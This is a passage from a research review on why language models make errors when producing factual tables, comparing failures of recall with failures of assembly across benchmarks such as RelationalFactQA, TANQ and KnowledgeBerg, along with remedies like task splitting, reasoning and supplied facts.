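GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts, and most of their remaining errors are failures of recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts encoded rises with size, from 14.3% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 76.4% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

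In models trained to think before they answer, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it did not encode. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model reach what its weights already contain. GPT-4.1 has no such training, and asking it to reason step by step recovered about a third of its unrecalled facts.

Recall was weakest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most popular pages and 63.3% of those from the least popular. A long table is likely to include many obscure entities, so a model may fail to recall much of it even if its weights contain every value.

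The direction of a question also mattered. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the direction of the original text and 74% when asked in reverse. But the models could often recognize an answer they could not produce. With multiple-choice questions, reverse questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

Rephrasing a question without changing its direction made no significant difference to overall success rates in 104 statistical tests. A model could still get different facts right under each phrasing, so a paired test of table cells should keep several wordings. Direction and the number of attempts seem more important, though.

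### Recognizing a row is easier than listing it

The difference between recall and recognition affects how to test for missing rows. If a model omits a county from a list but outputs "yes" when asked whether that county exists, that output shows only that the model can recognize the name.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, made a similar comparison using a task that requires no stored facts. They gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as that the word must contain a double letter. The models either judged one word at a time or wrote out all the words that fit. Across Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, F1 scores rose with size from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. Most of the listing errors were omissions.

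The models could see every candidate in both versions, so the gap cannot come from failed recall. It may arise because it is hard to check many candidates in one pass, or to decide when to stop. The gap may be limited to models that answer immediately, since it almost disappeared when GPT-5.1 could reason first. Even so, the result shows that a model can omit rows for reasons other than recall, and that correct yes-or-no answers about items are poor evidence that the model could have listed them.

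### What it means to know a cell

The share of WikiProfile facts that GPT-4.1 appears to know depends on the test. It is 96% when the model has to continue the original text, 77% when it answers four questions after reasoning, and 66% when it answers them immediately. GPT-4.1 also had the best tuple similarity in RelationalFactQA, so these differences bear directly on the claim that models know the facts and fail only to assemble them.

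If knowing a fact means encoding it, the claim that models know the cells they get wrong is nearly always true for well-documented facts. But it explains little about tables, because GPT-4.1 would also "know" many of the answers it gets wrong when asked one question at a time. The strictest definition is too strict for tables because it requires the model to recall the fact in both directions, and a table cell usually needs only one, such as from a county to its area.

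Any cut-off is also unreliable for facts near the border. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, it will get more than half of eight attempts right only 59% of the time. It will pass that test on all four of four such questions only 12% of the time, if the results are independent. A comparison of tables with single questions should therefore use the share of correct answers for each cell instead of sorting cells into known and unknown.

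The findings of Calderon and colleagues support the claim by Satriani and colleagues that models hold many of the facts they get wrong, but undermine their assumption that models can reliably recall those facts one at a time. WikiProfile and RelationalFactQA contain different facts, so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't show how many table errors are due to recall. But if a leading model answering without thinking fails to recall about a quarter to a third of prominent Wikipedia facts, ordinary recall errors could cause many mistakes in a table.

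Unreliable recall could also produce a real composition gap. GPT-5 can recall about a fifth of the facts in WikiProfile only when it thinks. If a model divides its thinking among all the cells of a table, as the models in Li and colleagues' study did among questions, it may not think enough about each one to recover these facts. If their formula held for the 136 cells of an average table in RelationalFactQA, each cell would receive only about 7% of the thinking it would receive alone. That extends the formula far beyond the 20 questions they tested, so the true figure could be quite different. A gap with this cause would appear in models that think and be largest for obscure facts.

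Writing a table can also help a model recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models recall single facts better after writing related ones, an effect it calls factual priming. The finished cells of a row are related facts, so they could make the next cell easier to recall. This might be why Llama 3.1 405B gave better values in whole tables than when Berkovitch and colleagues prompted it cell by cell. A test that counts only the cells a model gets right when asked for them individually but wrong in the table would miss this effect.

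The county table in RelationalFactQA could be used to test whether the model knew the areas it got wrong. Excluding three counties that do not exist, the table had 48 rows, and 11 of the areas (23%) were right. Asking for each of the 48 areas alone, eight times, would take only 384 short prompts. If the model also got about 23% right that way, poor recall would be enough to explain the wrong areas. If it got 80% right, something about writing the table must have caused most of the errors.

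## Whether splitting the task, reasoning or supplied facts close the gap

A user who gets a bad table can break the request into smaller prompts, let the model reason before it answers, or supply the facts. These remedies work on different parts of the task, so whether they help is evidence about what went wrong:

| Remedy | If the model cannot recall the facts | If the model cannot assemble them |
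|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts for keys, rows or cells | Little change | Large improvement |
| Reasoning before the answer | Single facts improve as much as tables | Tables improve more than single facts |
| Facts supplied in the prompt | Large improvement | Little change |

Most real results fall between these extremes, and each remedy also changes something besides the part of the task it targets.

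### Fetching the keys, then the values

Saeed, De Cao and Papotti (2023), in *Querying Large Language Models with SQL*, built the first version of Galois, the system behind the two-step method in RelationalFactQA. Suppose a user wants the cities with more than a million people whose mayors are under 40. Galois handles the request as follows:

1. An ordinary database program turns the SQL query into a plan made of simple operations.
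2. Galois prompts the model for the keys, which here are names of cities and names of politicians. It keeps asking for more until the model returns nothing new.
3. It checks each key against the filter in a separate prompt, such as whether Chicago has more than a million people.
4. It prompts for any other value it needs, such as the mayor of each remaining city.
5. It cleans up the answers, for instance by turning "1k" into 1000.
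6. Ordinary Python code matches the mayors with the politicians and computes any totals or averages.

The model answers short questions, about 110 per query on average for GPT-3, and the software builds the table from the answers.

Saeed and colleagues compared Galois with a plain question, and with a plain question accompanied by a worked example of the steps. They used 46 queries on general topics such as geography and airports. These are the shares of cell values that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, got right:

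| Method | All queries | Filters only | Totals and averages | Joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galois | 50% | 80% | 29% | 0% |
| Plain question | 44% | 71% | 20% | 8% |
| Plain question with worked example | 41% | 71% | 13% | 0% |

Galois got more values from the same model than a plain question did, which is evidence of a composition gap. But the difference was only six points, and half of the values were still wrong or missing even though the model didn't have to assemble anything. Totals also scored poorly, although software computed them, because the model still supplied the values.

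The joins, however, failed because the model might write the same value differently in separate answers, such as "IT" and "ITA" for Italy's country code, and the software could not match them. A model that writes a whole table has its earlier values in context and can follow their format. Splitting the request into separate prompts removes that context, which can create a new problem when the answers are assembled.

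### Whole tables against single cells

In their 2025 version of Galois, Satriani and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work between Llama 3.1 70B and the software. The last column of the table shows how many millions of tokens the model read and wrote.

| Method | Cell F1 | Tuple similarity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.237 | 0.065 | 0.83 |
| SQL query in the prompt | 0.431 | 0.351 | 0.33 |
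| Keys first, then one prompt per cell | 0.518 | 0.389 | 19.71 |
| Whole filtered tables, software does the rest | 0.543 | 0.448 | 0.95 |
| Galois chooses the method for each query | 0.563 | 0.464 | 1.72 |

Prompting for single cells beat both ways of asking for the finished answer. Prompting for whole filtered tables and leaving joins and totals to the software did better still, with about a twentieth of the tokens. This suggests that writing many values at once is not the main obstacle, though the comparison is imperfect because the cell-by-cell method had to list every entity before filtering, while the whole-table method included the filters in its prompts. Much of the improvement still seems to come from having software do the database operations. Berkovitch and colleagues, whose Wikipedia tables required no such operations, found that split prompts helped some models and hurt others.

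Satriani and colleagues also ran 13 queries about American presidents and the same 13 about Venezuelan presidents. They scored the answers with the average of cell F1, tuple similarity and a measure of whether each answer had the right number of rows. With the best version of Galois, Llama scored 0.862 on the American presidents and 0.482 on the Venezuelan ones. With plain questions, it scored 0.263 and 0.203. Splitting the task helped with both countries but left a large difference between them. The recall explanation predicts such a difference when one set of facts is less familiar. Lists of Venezuelan presidents are probably also rarer in training text, so a learned list order could contribute.

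### Splitting questions for stronger models

Newer models benefit less from having their questions split for them. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,433 closed-book questions that require several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The researchers checked by hand a breakdown of every question into steps. The steps for this example are to list the members, name their capitals and compare the capitals.

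They posed each question in three ways. The model answered it directly, answered all the steps in one response, or answered each step in a separate prompt that did not include the original question. The results for two of the six question sets were:

| Model | Bamboogle: direct | All steps in one response | Separate prompts | MuSiQue: direct | All steps in one response | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
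| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 37.4% | 32.8% | 11.7% | 13.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5% | 72.3% | 68.3% | 24.5% | 34.1% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.7% | 75.6% | 80.5% | 37.2% | 37.6% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |

Llama gained more than 20 points on Bamboogle, while GPT-5.1 gained about three there and lost almost eight on MuSiQue when it answered the steps in separate prompts. The researchers suggest that the strongest models have already learned to break questions down. GPT-5.1 also reasoned before it answered, even when the prompt asked for a direct answer, so it could work through the steps itself and splitting the prompts added little.

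The remaining errors look more like failures of recall. When a leading model gave different answers to the direct question and to the version with all the steps laid out, both answers were wrong in 67% of the cases reviewed. A wrong answer to the second version means the model failed on at least one step, but that step could have been a comparison rather than the recall of a fact.

These questions have short answers, so the disappearing benefit is evidence about joins more than about long tables.

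### Reasoning also improves single facts

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning also helps models recall single facts, which don't need organizing. So if reasoning improves a table, that doesn't by itself show that the model knew the values and only needed room to organize them. *Thinking to Recall* tested models whose reasoning could be switched on and off, mostly on questions that need only one fact. Reasoning raised accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The gain was no larger on questions labeled as requiring reasoning or several steps, though there were few of these.

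The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another set of simple questions. The repeated sentence contains no plan and no facts, so the extra computation alone must have helped the model recall answers. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model wrote down related facts, but models that wrote false facts while reasoning were more likely to give a wrong answer.

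Reasoning could improve a table simply by improving each cell, so a fair test allows the same reasoning when the model is asked for single cells.

*REAP*, an entry in the shared task on closed-book listing, first has the model reason about a relation, using a prompt written for that relation, and check whether the correct list might be empty. A second stage turns the result into a clean list. Without this procedure, Mistral-24B and Gemma-2-9B performed about equally badly, partly because both had trouble with the output format. With it, Mistral reached an F1 of 0.65 and Gemma 0.51. Mistral, the larger model, did better on obscure items such as small islands and club stadiums, presumably because it could recall more of them. The procedure changed the prompt, the reasoning and the formatting at once, so the improvement cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

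### Tables with the facts at hand

*TANQ* (Akhtar, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a test whose answers are tables, poses the same questions with and without supplying the facts needed to answer them. One question asks which Indian films Kamal Haasan both wrote and directed, with the composer and release year of each. The 1,074 test questions have small answers, since tables in the full dataset average 6.7 rows and 4 columns. Most questions also require an operation such as filtering by date.

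In the closed-book setting, the models had only the question and three worked examples. In the "oracle" setting, the prompt also contained a passage, table or fact box from Wikipedia for every cell, mixed with material from other questions. People who did 100 of the tables with the same evidence had an F1 score of 73.0. This score gives partial credit for similar spellings and close numbers, so it isn't comparable with the cell F1 of other studies.

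| Model | Closed-book | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 30.7 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 45.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 32.0 | 38.4 |

The evidence roughly doubled the scores of Gemini Flash and GPT-4o. If the human score is a realistic ceiling, the evidence closed about 71% of the gap to that ceiling for Gemini Flash, 44% for GPT-4o and 16% for Gemini Pro. Recall was therefore a large part of the problem for Gemini Flash, while Gemini Pro must have had serious trouble using facts it could read. These shares are rough because the evidence also names the entities and shows what kind of value belongs in each column, in addition to supplying the values.

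When the prompt supplied the evidence, the most common error was a missing row. In a hand-checked sample, Gemini Pro left out at least one expected entity in 80.4% of tables, and GPT-4o did so in 27.5%. At least one cell was wrong in 14.9% of Gemini Pro's tables and 9.8% of GPT-4o's. A model doesn't need to recall a film that its prompt describes, so these omissions are direct evidence that some missing rows come from assembly, at least in models of that period.

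The closed-book scores give little evidence that asking for more attributes makes recall worse. Gemini Flash scored 30.7 when a question asked for one attribute of each entity and 29.4 when it asked for ten. PaLM-2, an older Google model with the best closed-book score (47.6), scored 48.4 and 48.9 on the same comparison. GPT-4.1 did lose surnames in the football experiment, but the widest table there had 57 columns, and a limit that appears at 50 columns may not matter at ten.

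### When the model has to search

Searching adds work that a closed-book model doesn't have to do. Akhtar and colleagues also gave PaLM-2 tools to search Wikipedia and run calculations. The model had to find the entities, look up their attributes, apply any filter and build the table. Its F1 was 34.5, about 13 points below its closed-book score.

They examined 50 of these attempts. In 19, the answer lacked some entities, often because the model stopped at the first list it found. For example, a director's page might mention a few films in the introduction, and the model would not read on to find the others. In 10, the model ignored a filter, and in 6 it found the entities but not all of their attributes. The model's score fell from 30.2 with one attribute to 18.1 with ten, while its closed-book score held steady.

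Giving a model access to a source therefore tests assembly less well than supplying the facts, because a search agent can fail by never finding a fact. An agent that stops at the first list it finds also resembles a closed-book model that stops early. PaLM-2 dates from 2023, so its results are weak evidence of how well the search agents of late 2026 build tables.

### Supplying the complete set

*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of a set separately from the ability to work with it. It contains 1,183 questions that each ask for a complete set, such as the 88 constellations astronomers recognize. Another 4,800 multiple-choice questions, based on these, require operations on the sets, such as filtering, counting and comparing. A typical multiple-choice question requires a set of 12 members and four operations. With eight to ten options, guessing would be right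 10% to 12.5% of the time.

They tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. These are the average scores on the multiple-choice questions under six prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 31.9% |
| Model first lists the items it considers relevant | 33.3% |
| Complete set supplied | 33.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.1% |
| Model lists items and reasons step by step | 34.4% |
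| Complete set supplied, with step-by-step reasoning | 46.8% |

Supplying the set added 2.0 points and reasoning added 2.2, but doing both added 14.9. The models apparently lacked the sets and also needed written steps to use them. Because each remedy helped little alone, researchers who test only one could wrongly conclude that it addresses the wrong cause.

Accuracy was still below 50% with both remedies. This doesn't necessarily show that the model fails to work with known facts, because the supplied set contains only names, in effect the keys of the table. To answer a question that sorts the members by some property, the model still has to recall that property for each one.

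Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a model listed a set and whether it correctly answered questions based on that set (a rank correlation of 0.0023). They take this as a sign that failures go beyond missing knowledge, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a better list may not produce more correct answers until it is complete. For example, a model that lists 9 of 12 members will get a count wrong, as will one that lists 3. When the models reasoned step by step, supplying the complete set raised accuracy from 34.1% to 46.8%, so knowing the set clearly mattered.

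Gemini 3 Flash, a newer closed model, answered 65.2% of the questions correctly with step-by-step reasoning and no supplied set. The researchers classified 100 of its errors. In 42, the model omitted or misstated members of the set, in 38 it made a mistake in an operation such as counting, and in 17 it failed to identify what the question required. The other three were formatting problems. By this classification, recall and assembly errors were almost equally common in the sample.

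### Why one model scores 24 and 81

Gemma 3 12B had an F1 of 23.8 on the listing questions in KnowledgeBerg. The same model scored between 81 and 93 in the study of canonical order by Schrader and colleagues, when it listed sets without a starting item. Set size cannot explain the difference, since half of KnowledgeBerg's sets have 12 members or fewer, and Gemma did best on short lists in the other study.

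The choice of sets probably explains much of the difference. Schrader and colleagues used well-known sets, while many in KnowledgeBerg depend on a particular document. One question asks for the important parts and terms in Indian Railways switch assembly, and its ten correct answers range from "tongue rail" to "bolts". A model could know a lot about railway switches and still produce a different list.

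Another asks for the parts of the alimentary tract according to training materials from the US National Cancer Institute, which list the large intestine and the rectum separately. A multiple-choice question based on the list asks whether more parts come before or after the stomach, and the expected answer is that one more comes after. A model that counts the rectum as part of the large intestine, as anatomy books often do, would find three on each side and be marked wrong. That error would not show whether the model can recall facts or assemble them.

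The matching rules may also lower the scores. KnowledgeBerg's software splits an answer at every comma, semicolon and line break and treats each piece as an item. It accepts exact matches, and another language model judges the rest, with instructions to reject an item if unsure. If a model listed all eight planets and followed each with a comma and a short description, the software would count 16 items, 8 of them correct. Precision would be 0.5, recall 1 and F1 0.67, even though the model had named every planet correctly.

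This could explain why Qwen3.5-27B had the best score on the reasoning questions, 44.2%, but an F1 of only 12.2 on the lists, less than half that of the smaller Phi-4 14B. Qwen may have known fewer of the sets, but it may also have written its lists in a form that the software handled badly.

Differences in the prompts may matter too, because Schrader and colleagues explicitly asked for a bulleted list. KnowledgeBerg reports a limit of 512 tokens for the reasoning questions, which could have cut off some step-by-step answers but probably had little effect on the averages. When the models had up to 4,096 tokens and the most common of four sampled reasoned answers was used, average accuracy was 33.5%, slightly lower than the 34.1% for step-by-step reasoning alone.

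Gemma's higher score therefore shows that a model of this size can recite familiar sets, while its lower score reflects both unfamiliar sets and strict scoring. Neither is a good estimate of how many rows the model would find in a typical table.

### Reasoning models of late 2026

TANQ is as dated as the earlier table tests, and the balance between recall and assembly may be different in the reasoning models of late 2026.

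The closest evidence on newer models comes from a very different subject, the traditional Chinese calendar, which names each day with one of sixty pairs of characters. In one form of Chinese fortune-telling, a birth chart consists of four such pairs, and fixed rules determine how any two pairs are related, for example whether they clash. In *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*, Han and Liu (2026) gave models a chart and a day and asked for every relation between that day's pair and each pair in the chart. The answer is in effect a four-row table, and it counted as correct only if all four rows were right.

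The researchers supplied more and more of the facts. These are the results when the question named the day's pair:

| Facts supplied | Qwen3-32B, answering immediately | Claude models, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | 86–95% |
| Complete list of relations, including irrelevant ones | 1% | 99–100% |
| Only the relations in the question, row by row | 92% | not needed |

Qwen failed to assemble the facts in the complete list, since every fact it needed was in the prompt. It often attached a relation to the wrong pair. If the list gave a type of relation between two pairs in the chart, Qwen wrongly reported that type for the day's pair in 34.9% of cases, compared with 10.3% for types that were not on the list. This measures poor row alignment, which can at best be inferred from the table tests. Some reasoning models instead ignored correct information. When Qwen3-4B reasoned, its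 accuracy on one kind of question with supplied facts fell from 98% to 67%, because it worked out the facts again and got them wrong.

The Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, all set to low reasoning effort) solved most of the questions from memory and made almost no errors with the complete list. For these models, a small table with a few related facts in each row is no longer a serious assembly problem. But the answers follow from a small set of rules that a model can apply once it remembers them, unlike the areas of 3,000 counties. Four rows are also too few to test whether a model stops early or loses its place in a long list.
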